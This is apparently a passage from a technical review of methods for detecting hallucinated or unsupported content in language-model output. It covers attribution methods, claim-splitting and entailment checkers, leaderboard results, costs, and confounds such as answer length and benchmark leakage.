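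TPA then divides each attention contribution among four parts of the text: the question, the retrieved text, the earlier generated tokens and the most recent token. It first splits the contribution among the heads by applying softmax to the change each head makes to the token's logit. It then splits each head's share among the four parts according to the head's attention weights.

Suppose "exports" has a probability of 0.95, of which 0.55 comes from feed-forward layers, 0.30 from attention in one layer and 0.10 from the final normalization. The attention layer has two heads, which raise the token's logit by 2 and 1. Applying softmax to these values gives the heads 73% and 27% of the 0.30, or 0.22 and 0.08. If the first head places 90% of its attention on earlier generated tokens and 10% on the retrieved text, 0.20 of its share goes to the generated tokens and 0.02 to the retrieved text.

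These later divisions are less exact than the total. Softmax shares are always positive, so even a head that lowered the logit by 1 would get 5% of the credit here. Splitting the credit among tokens in proportion to attention weight also ignores the information the head took from each token.

### Taking account of word class

Lu and colleagues point out that a large feed-forward contribution is normal for "the" or "of" but suspicious for a name. So they use a standard program to label every word with one of 18 classes, such as noun, verb or numeral. Tokens that form part of a word get the word's label. TPA averages each of the seven contributions within each class, which gives 126 numbers per answer. They then train a set of decision-tree classifiers on labelled answers to detect which patterns accompany hallucination.

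The table compares TPA's AUROCs on RAGTruth with those of ReDeEP's segment version and NoVo, which uses the size of the outputs from selected attention heads.

| Model | TPA | NoVo | ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.91 | 0.84 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.79 | not tested |

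TPA did best for four of the five models. The labels for Qwen3-8B came from Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed moderately with human labels on other RAGTruth answers (kappa 0.64). Lu and colleagues also report results on a small second dataset, Dolly, but most of the AUROCs they list there for older methods match the correlation coefficients in ReDeEP's paper, so that comparison is unusable.

Separating the word classes helped with every model tested. Averaging the contributions over all words instead lowered F1 on RAGTruth from 0.72 to 0.71 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.80 to 0.75 for the 13B model, and by 0.02 to 0.04 for Mistral and Llama 3. This supports the idea that the same internal signal means something different for a preposition than for a noun.

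Word class still cannot distinguish a rewording from a change of claim, because "rose" and "fell" are both verbs. Averaging also remains a problem, because one unsupported noun, such as "exports", could go unnoticed when averaged with a dozen supported ones.

The patterns differed between models too. When the final normalization contributed heavily to numerals, the answer was more likely to be hallucinated in Llama 2 7B but more likely to be sound in the 13B model. The most informative measurement was the retrieved text's contribution to nouns for Llama 2 and Mistral, and to prepositions for Llama 3. TPA therefore needs labelled answers for each new model. It also took about 20 seconds per answer on a data-centre GPU, although processing all the tokens at once would be faster.

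### When stored knowledge helps

ReDeEP treats a large contribution from stored knowledge as a warning sign, but even a faithful summary requires stored knowledge. This knowledge supplies the grammar and the vocabulary needed to replace "climbed" with "rose". A model may also add background that is factually correct but unfaithful because the source omits it. The table separates a word's origin from the support for it.

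| Word in the answer | Origin | Supported by this company's report? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Copied from the report | Yes |
| rose | The model's knowledge of synonyms for "climbed" | Yes |
| exports | A phrase common in training texts | No |
| exports | Copied from another company's report, retrieved by mistake | No |

Sun and colleagues' own results suggest that stored knowledge can help. They compared hallucinated answers with truthful answers to questions that the model could also answer without documents. In the truthful answers, the copying heads had higher external context scores and the late feed-forward layers had lower parametric knowledge scores. Having the right answer in memory was therefore associated with better use of the source.

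*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) challenges ReDeEP's interpretation more directly. The researchers studied citations in long reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. A citation is wrong if, for example, the model correctly states that the usual dose of a drug is 100 mg but cites a document that gives a different dose. When the model wrote the cited document's number, the researchers measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward layer added to the hidden state. If stored knowledge were mainly a source of error, these vectors should be longer for wrong citations.

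The feed-forward layers' updates were larger for correct citations in both models. Dassen and colleagues suggest that these layers were confirming what the model had read. This is plausible but not certain, because the length of an update measures how strongly a layer acts, not what it adds. The study included only 93 wrong citations by one model and 107 by the other, and a language model labelled them. ReDeEP's two scores had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67 on the same citations, depending on the model and classifier, so the scores do not transfer well to this type of error.

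An instruction to use only the source can also suppress knowledge that the user would have wanted. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered about 84% of a set of factual questions correctly without documents, but about six percentage points fewer with retrieved ones. Without documents, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team, but when given documents it replied that it lacked enough information. When the researchers supplied true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The prompt without documents necessarily had different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact. Declining was still the faithful response, and it would score well on a measure that penalizes reliance on stored knowledge.

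Detecting errors that come from stored knowledge seems to be a separate problem from detecting departures from a supplied text. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that a detector trained on answers with source documents had an AUROC of 0.94 when the supplied text contradicted the model's stored knowledge, but only 0.69 when there was no text.

### When retrieved text misleads

High reliance on retrieved text is safe only if the text is about the right subject. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5, a general model that accepts images, write reports on 100 chest X-ray studies. In one condition, the model saw only the X-ray. In another, it also received the reports of three similar-looking X-rays from other patients, and in a third, three deliberately mismatched reports. A program then extracted the findings from each generated report and compared them with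 those in the radiologist's report.

| Reports in the prompt | Generated reports with an unsupported finding | With an unsupported finding that was in the retrieved reports | F1 for findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Similar X-rays | 80% | 76% | 0.40 |
| Mismatched | 98% | 98% | 0.04 |

When the retrieved reports were mismatched, every generated report shared at least one finding with them and contained a run of eight or more words that appeared in them but not in the radiologist's report. Some of the copied phrases, such as "right breast is absent", described other patients' medical devices and surgical history.

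A finding could appear in both texts by chance, because three full reports mention many conditions. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers compared the reports the model wrote from the X-ray alone with the retrieved reports, which it had not received. An unsupported finding also appeared in the retrieved reports in 18% of cases, far below the 76% and 98% in the table.

The study's test set had only 27 patients, and LLaVA-1.5 is an old model that was not built for radiology. It missed most of the real findings in every condition. A specialist model might copy less. Still, retrieval doubled the F1 when the reports came from similar X-rays, so copying supplied correct findings as well as false ones.

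These errors are the reverse of the ones ReDeEP is designed to detect. The model attended to the retrieved reports and copied their words, so a detector that measured reliance on retrieved text would probably rate the copied findings as well grounded. A correct finding that the model took from the patient's X-ray would not count as reliance on retrieved text, even though the X-ray is the evidence the findings should be judged against. ReDeEP and TPA both avoid this problem by assuming that the retrieved text is relevant and correct.

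The retrieval system's similarity scores did not distinguish unsafe reports from safe ones. When Idoko and colleagues divided the studies into four groups by the similarity of the closest match, the shares with a copied false finding were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%, from least to most similar. X-rays can look alike because of anatomy and camera position even when only one patient is ill. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no disease label, the system retrieved at least one report of disease. Keeping only reports whose findings overlapped with the patient's own removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved text without losing any useful ones. But that filter used the radiologist's findings, which a system writing the first report on an X-ray would not have.

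## How well does checking the claims against the source work?

Probabilities, attention weights and log ratios are indirect evidence that the source supports a claim. A detector can instead compare the finished text with the source and ignore how the model produced it. The predictability of the word "exports" then doesn't affect the result.

Suppose the answer is "Revenue rose by 12% in 2025, driven by exports. It reached £4.6 million." The source is still "Revenue climbed 12% to £4.6 million in 2025", but this is now one line in a long report. A checker usually works in five steps:

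1. Split the answer into claims: revenue rose by 12% in 2025, exports drove the rise, and it reached £4.6 million.
2. Resolve references so that each claim makes sense alone. "It" becomes "revenue", and "the rise" becomes "the 12% rise in revenue in 2025".
3. Find the passage in the source that is most relevant to each claim.
4. Judge whether the passage implies the claim, with an entailment model or a general language model.
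5. Combine the verdicts. For faithfulness, one unsupported claim is enough to flag the answer.

The claims about the 12% and the £4.6 million pass the check, although their wording differs from the source. The claim about exports fails because the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a working version of this check for scientific claims. A language model splits each claim into facts of at most 25 words. The system cuts the source into overlapping windows of about 420 characters and picks the window whose embedding is closest to each fact. A small checker, MiniCheck-7B, then estimates the probability that the window supports the fact. Facts at 0.80 or above count as supported, and those at 0.25 or below as refuted. For anything in between, the system searches trusted websites and scores the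 fact again. A user checking faithfulness to the source would have to turn this search off, because a newspaper article about the company's exports could make the unsupported claim pass.

In the last step, a language model reads the claim, the source and the labelled facts and gives an overall verdict. When Vinod and Erk replaced this step with a majority vote, F1 on 300 biomedical claims fell from 66.7% to 52.1%. A majority vote is a poor rule for finding added content, since the revenue answer would pass with only two of its three claims supported.

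### Why word overlap is not enough

Counting shared words would be much simpler. The table shows how many words of each sentence also appear in the revenue source.

| Sentence | Words found in the source | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue fell 12% to £4.6 million in 2025 | 7 of 8 | No |
| Revenue rose by 12% in 2025 | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Revenue rose by 12% in 2025, driven by exports | 4 of 9 | No |
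| Turnover went up 12% | 1 of 4 | Yes |

No threshold separates the supported sentences from the others. The contradiction has the most overlap and the loosest faithful rewording has the least.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, found the same problem in tool calls, where a model fills in the parameters of a software function, such as the destination and date of a flight booking. The source here is the conversation with the user, and a value counts as hallucinated if the user never stated or implied it, however plausible it is. Flagging every value that does not appear in the conversation, either verbatim or after simple normalization, would catch 48.9% of the hallucinated values and wrongly flag 26.8% of the grounded ones. This check misses hallucinated values because models often build them from unrelated parts of the conversation. It can wrongly flag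 a grounded value when, for example, the model has turned "tomorrow" into a calendar date.

The next table gives AUROCs for detecting tool calls with invented values, written by Qwen3-4B.

| Detector | Tasks like those in training | Different tasks | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.670 | 0.731 | not reported |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.639 | 0.460 | over 12 s |
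| Trained judge that reads only text | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.88 s |
| Trained adapter that reads hidden states | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.06 s |

The best detector is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that processes the model's hidden states as the model writes the call, rather than checking the text. The judge, a separate 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples, scored 0.915, which better indicates how well text comparison can work. At its normal setting, it still missed 41% of the calls with invented values. Both detectors did poorly on the different tasks when another model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, wrote the calls (0.630 for the judge and 0.649 for the adapter).

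Some values were only partly grounded. If a user says "2 PM" and the tool requires a full date and time, the model may keep the time and invent the date. The adapter sometimes missed these cases, and a checker that gives one verdict for the whole value could miss them too.

### Splitting without changing the claim

Tool calls are already divided into fields, but prose has to be split into claims, and splitting a sentence can change its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense alone but leaves out the topic, electric vehicles. A checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was right.

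Claimify uses a language model to split text into claims in three stages. Selection removes anything that cannot be checked, such as opinions. Disambiguation looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows more than one reading. Decomposition writes out the separate claims and puts any context it inferred in square brackets, so that readers can see what it added.

Claimify looks for one kind of ambiguity that is close to the running example. When a sentence reports that John emphasized the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", either John made the point about mentorship or the writer added it. Likewise, "The chief executive said revenue rose by 12%, driven by exports" could attribute the explanation to the chief executive or to the writer. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify rewrites the sentence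 to make that interpretation explicit. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any unambiguous parts.

Discarding a sentence out of caution prevents misquotation but leaves the sentence unchecked. A detector of unsupported content should report discarded sentences as unchecked instead of letting them pass.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four splitters on 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o did the splitting for all four and also judged the results.

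| Splitter | Claims that follow from the original text | Checkable information covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Even with Claimify, about an eighth of the checkable information never reached the later steps. If the missing part is "driven by exports", a perfect entailment model still cannot check whether the source supports it.

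Splitting a claim too finely causes a different error. Suppose a source reads "Revenue rose 5% in 2025, while costs rose 12%", and the model writes "Revenue rose by 12% in 2025". A checker that looks separately for the subject, the amount and the year will find all three, even though the claim is false. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, tested a similar method that divides claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. This method lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, in the worst case from 88.7% to 61.1%. Comparing the extracted evidence with the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

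The evidence on whether to split single sentences is mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the original MiniCheck checkers, reports that splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 percentage points, lowered the best MiniCheck model's score by 1.4, and made checking two to four times as expensive. In Vinod and Erk's tests, however, F1 fell by 6.4 points without splitting. Their claims were dense biomedical statements, and the final judge was given the whole claim again, which may have prevented the errors that Dey and Collomosse describe.

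### Evidence in several places

A report might give revenue of £4.6 million for 2025 on one page and £4.1 million for 2024 forty pages later. Together the figures support the claim that revenue rose 12%, but a 420-character window can contain only one of them, so the checker would reject a correct claim. Longer passages reduce this risk but take more computation to process. The closest passage can also be on the right topic without supporting the claim. For "exports drove the growth", the search might return "Exports made up 40% of sales", which a weak checker could accept as support.

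A checker sometimes has to combine pieces of evidence even when they are close together. *MiniCheck* discusses an interview in which one speaker says airlines will blame disruption on the weather and labour problems. Another replies, "Weather, I understand", and objects only to the labour excuse. A summary claims that experts reject both excuses. To catch the error, a checker has to connect the two speakers' remarks and notice that the claim is only half right.

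The researchers trained their checkers on artificial examples of this kind. GPT-4 took a fact from a human-written claim and wrote two sentences that implied the fact only in combination. For "Revenue rose by 12%", the two sentences could give the revenue for 2024 and for 2025. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing both sentences. Removing one of them left a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. A second procedure started from real documents and removed their sentences one at a time.

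Training on about 14,000 such examples, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, was enough to bring a model with 770 million parameters close to GPT-4 (74.7% versus 75.3%). These scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing gives 50%.

For training, the researchers put contradictions and neutral cases in a single class. A low score from such a checker therefore means "not supported", which is what a faithfulness check should detect. Vinod and Erk's label, "refuted", is too strong because the source may not mention exports.

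*MiniCheck* checks a claim against each source document separately and counts it as supported if any one document supports it. If the 2024 and 2025 figures were in different annual reports, it would mark the 12% as unsupported unless the user joined the reports into one text.

### Numbers, negation and loose rewording

A simple rule for numbers is to reject any claim with a figure that the source lacks. This would reject "2024 revenue was about £4.1 million", which follows from the revenue source by arithmetic. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that a rule that compares numbers, used in a checker their company sells, rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. The test had over three times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so the rule rejected just under 0.5% of each class and gained almost nothing.

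Negation can cause errors both when the output is split into claims and when those claims are checked. "Revenue did not rise because of exports" usually means that revenue rose for another reason, but a splitter could extract "Revenue did not rise". An entailment model can also miss a small but decisive difference between two similar texts, as it did when Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP with longer contexts.

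Checkers also reject some faithful rewordings. GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models, accepted 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences paired with the pages they cite. One of the three models alone accepted 88%. On one-sentence news summaries from XSum, which paraphrase heavily, the figures were 65% and 77%. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents examine 30 of the errors on WiCE. The agents attributed most of GauntletScore's own mistakes to strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial detail missing from the source.

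Lighter rewording affects claim checking less. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models check claims against tables and figures from scientific papers, before and after a language model polished the claims. Accuracy mostly stayed the same. But a more cautious style, such as "approximately 46.6%" for "46.6%", raised the average probability of support in every model, by 0.02 to 0.06 for true claims and by 0.02 to 0.09 for false ones. Part of this increase is reasonable because a hedged claim is weaker and so easier to support. Annotators judged that 82% of the sampled rewordings kept the original meaning.

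### Results in late 2026

The main public comparison of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which its maintainers describe in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Its test set contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim has a source text and a human label. The table gives balanced accuracies for the five leading systems on 15 November 2026, along with the result Hobbs and Hinson report for GauntletScore.

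| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | Multi-sentence news summaries | Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 81.9% | 87.8% |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5% | 67.6% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0% | 67.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7% | 65.5% | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7% | 67.2% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
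| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5% | 63.9% | 82.7% | 89.2% |

The five leaders are decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Progress has been slow. On the ten datasets that were already in the benchmark in 2024, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, only three points more than GPT-4 did that year.

GauntletScore's lead on news summaries comes partly from checking each summary one sentence at a time. It got 15 cases right that one of its component models got wrong. In eight of them, the component model missed a single wrong detail because it checked a mostly correct summary as a whole. The result is uncertain because this dataset has only 57 unsupported claims.

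A checker with high balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore caught about 1,150 of the 1,269 unsupported claims but also flagged about 2,280 supported ones, so only about a third of its flags were correct. The less strict component model caught about 1,000, and nearly half of its flags were correct.

General language models can also check claims against a source. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Jev 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set. Both had to judge whether each claim was faithful to the supplied text, which gives different labels from judging whether it is factually correct.

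| | GPT-6 Astra | Jev 1.13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $8.93 | $0.05 |

The two models are almost equally accurate, but GPT-6 Astra catches more unsupported claims and also rejects more supported ones. Both models were wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, and giving GPT-6 Astra more time to reason hardly changed its score.

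Checkers of this kind also produce the published hallucination rates of new models. Vectara's leaderboard uses the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Hobbs and Hinson cite the leaderboard's results for 22 October 2026, when the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on summaries. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may add more unsupported content, but they may also paraphrase more freely and so trigger more false alarms.

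### Cost and access

Small checkers are cheap. In 2024, checking 13,000 claims cost about $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model, and $107 with GPT-4. A system can also use a cheap checker first and send only the uncertain cases to a large model. When Do Rosario and Atef simulated this with Jev and GPT-6 Astra, the cost fell to $2.92 per 1,000 claims, with about the same accuracy as GPT-6 Astra alone. However, the combination accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, and sending randomly chosen cases to the large model worked equally well.

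Methods that read a model's internals can be even faster, because the model has already done most of the computation. RAUQ added less than 1% to the running time, and the adapter for tool calls took about a fifteenth as long as the text judge. But these methods need access to the model's hidden states or attention weights, and trained detectors such as the adapter also need labelled examples for each new model.

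Even methods that need only token probabilities are becoming harder to use with commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Do Rosario and Atef also requested them for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's interface rejected the request. A text checker needs only the source and the answer, so it works with any model.

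## How far can the reported detection scores be trusted?

A detector can have a high AUROC without recognizing unsupported content if the hallucinated answers in a test also differ from the sound ones in a simpler way, such as length or style. A detector that had learned the simpler difference would fail on the revenue sentence, whose faithful and unsupported versions can have the same length and style.

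### Answer length

A very simple detector measures only the answer's length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The models were given no documents. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer correct, incorrect or refused, and refusals counted as hallucinations. These labels record factual correctness, not support from a source. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, for prompts that included five example answers.

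| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of those ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of the sampled answers are spread. For Mistral, average length beat every detector except semantic entropy. For Llama, the spread of lengths came within 0.04 of the best detector. But no length measure did this well on both models, and choosing the better one after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well length performs. The spread of lengths also captures more than length, since ten answers that range from three words to forty probably differ in content too.

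EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. Either detector may still measure more than length, since a model's answers might be both longer and less consistent when it lacks the relevant information.

Length can also distort the labels. Many studies label answers with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording reappears. Others use different criteria for correctness, and Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that researchers compare results across these criteria. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of over 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were correct, so a detector that reacts to length will agree with such labels. For Mistral on NQ-Open, without example answers, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852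 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower figure; relative to the original, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy changed less, with its average falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rising slightly for Llama. This is reassuring for the early results by Kuhn and colleagues, who also used word overlap.

Part of the link between length and hallucination is real, because most studies count an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported claim. If every claim had an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with *n* claims would be hallucinated with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10% for two claims and 64% for twenty. Length therefore helps predict whether an answer contains an unsupported claim, but not which claim it is. A detector that relied on length would also rate a long-winded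 paraphrase as more suspicious than a short invention.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, examined the effect of length in responses written from documents. They compared 46 estimators on RAGTruth, whose human labels record faithfulness, and on three tasks without documents. Among Llama 2 13B's responses to the RAGTruth prompts, unsupported content appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest fifth. Token count predicted unsupported content with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 estimators achieved for this model. Within each fifth, however, its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57. RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers and descriptions of data records, so length may partly have reflected which task a response came from.

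On Mistral's answers, CCP and the plain probability of the whole answer still performed above chance when length was roughly constant, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five length groups. Length therefore cannot explain their performance there. On both Llama models, the same two scores performed near or below chance.

Agnimo and colleagues also found that CCP and plain answer probability ranked answers similarly, with an average correlation of at least 0.78. CCP is designed to remove uncertainty about wording, but this correction changed the ranking of whole answers only slightly. Log ratios that compare predictions with and without the input often scored near the bottom, although only one of the four datasets supplied documents.

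Other collections have the same problem with length. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, with each pair sharing a question and a source. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. Three quarters of the hallucinated answers had at least 55 words, while half of the faithful ones had no more than 25. A detector could do well on these pairs by measuring length, without using the source. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which covers chest X-rays, detecting hallucinations by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.782 overall but 0.449 on narrow questions with short answers.

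Comparing answers of similar length, as Agnimo and colleagues did, is an easy safeguard. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did this for tool calls, and their adapter's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length groups. It fell to 0.865 for the longest tenth of calls, but that group had only 31.

### Answers supplied by the benchmark

Many tests use ready-made answers instead of ones the model has just written. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used four such datasets, each with 400 items, half true and half false. Simple classifiers trained on hidden states had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, while methods that compare sampled answers never exceeded 0.541.

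The second result comes from the test design. The sampling methods drew new answers to each question and ignored the supplied ones, so they gave the true and false answers to a question almost the same score. This made an AUROC near 0.5 unavoidable, and Aiersilan accepts that it does not show an inherent weakness in sampling.

The classifiers' near-perfect results should also be treated with caution. One dataset consists of statements such as "The capital of France is Paris" and the same statement with "Berlin" in place of "Paris". Its 400 items come from 78 facts, so a random split probably put the same facts in both the training and test data. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) describes a similar risk in RAG benchmarks. Passages from one answer resemble each other and rest on the same evidence, so a classifier that has seen a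 few of them in training may simply recognize the others.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured how much ready-made answers can inflate a score. Its classifier, which examines how hidden states change between layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, a set of questions with ready-made correct and hallucinated answers. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote its own answers to the questions, the AUROC fell to 0.62. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a baseline that only compares the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers. That result is less informative than it looks, because a detector in real use would not have the reference answer.

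### Attention entropy with and without a passage

HaluEval is also where attention performed best in Aiersilan's study. He measured how diffuse attention was at the answer's last token by calculating the entropy of the attention weights, averaged over a layer's heads. The table gives this measure's AUROC for detecting hallucinated answers.

| Dataset | Passage supplied? | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
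|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |
| FEVER (claims from Wikipedia) | No | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| Simple facts | No | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |

The HaluEval figures come from the first layer. The other figures are the best of three layers, so the first layer scored no higher on those datasets. Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. Without a passage, there is no such evidence to attend to.

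This fits the results, but the first layer can't do much more than match words. Its queries and keys depend only on each token and its position, because no earlier layer has combined information from different words. A head could find "12" in the passage when the answer ends in "12", but it has no representation of the claim that revenue rose by 12%. Low entropy may therefore mean that the answer's last word also appears in the passage. If so, a faithful rewording that ended in a new word would look much like an unsupported claim.

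Length is another possible cause, since *The Illusion of Progress* reports that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer. In a longer answer, the last token has more text to attend to and may be a different kind of token.

### Which detectors lead in which setting?

Comparing detectors across papers is difficult because each paper uses its own models, prompts and labels. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. Four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers, and GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as a whole. The next table groups the detectors by whether they need text alone, token probabilities, or internals such as hidden states. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the four models.

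| Setting | Text only | Probabilities | Internals | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | SAPLMA, 0.78 |
| Retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | SAPLMA, 0.75 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | PRISM, 0.66 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | MIND, 0.79 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | MIND, 0.80 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | Self-evaluation, 0.68 |
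| Tool calls | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | SAPLMA, 0.89 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | MIND, 0.74 |

SAPLMA, PRISM and MIND are classifiers that use hidden states, while self-evaluation asks the model whether its own answer is true. Detectors based on model internals have a clear lead only on tool calls and, by a smaller margin, scientific reasoning. The best of them score much higher than the group's average, partly because SAPLMA and PRISM, unlike most of the other methods, learn from labelled answers in the same dataset.

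Detection was hardest on summaries, where readers most need to tell rewording from added content. Semantic entropy averaged 0.58 on RAGTruth and 0.53 on summaries, little better than guessing, perhaps because the method puts faithful summaries into separate groups when they select different facts.

A detector's rank in one setting is also a poor predictor of its rank in another. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When the model stayed the same and the dataset changed, tau averaged 0.09 to 0.13.

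Even results on one dataset can conflict. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 on RAGTruth in tests by Li and colleagues, but 0.46 in tests by Hussain and Kantarcioglu. Li and colleagues had each model write new answers to the RAGTruth prompts, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used human-labeled answers, which probably came from models other than the one whose hidden states they examined. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that every method they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, though their own results range from 0.39 to 0.78.

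Detection can still work, however, when it uses the hidden states of a model that did not write the answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.838 this way for summaries, its weakest task on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's weak results are more likely due to having only about 400 training answers, while a single hidden state in their main model contains 8,192 numbers. *Mycelium* (2026) accordingly treats a detection score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together.

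### Names and dates in long answers

A score for a whole answer can hide a single invented detail, but a detector can also score each name, date or citation separately. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers that use a model's hidden states to score each token as it is generated. An entity, such as a name or date, gets the highest score of any of its tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the entities by searching the web for evidence that each was real and correct.

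On long factual answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the best version of the classifier, which also adds a small set of trainable weights to the model, had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long answers. On medical questions that the classifier had not trained on, the figures were 0.91 and 0.60. Classifiers trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long ones, so good results on trivia are weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on longer texts.

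The best version caught 72% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, the detector would flag 72 of them along with 90 sound ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

The labels are also noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. When the researchers inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

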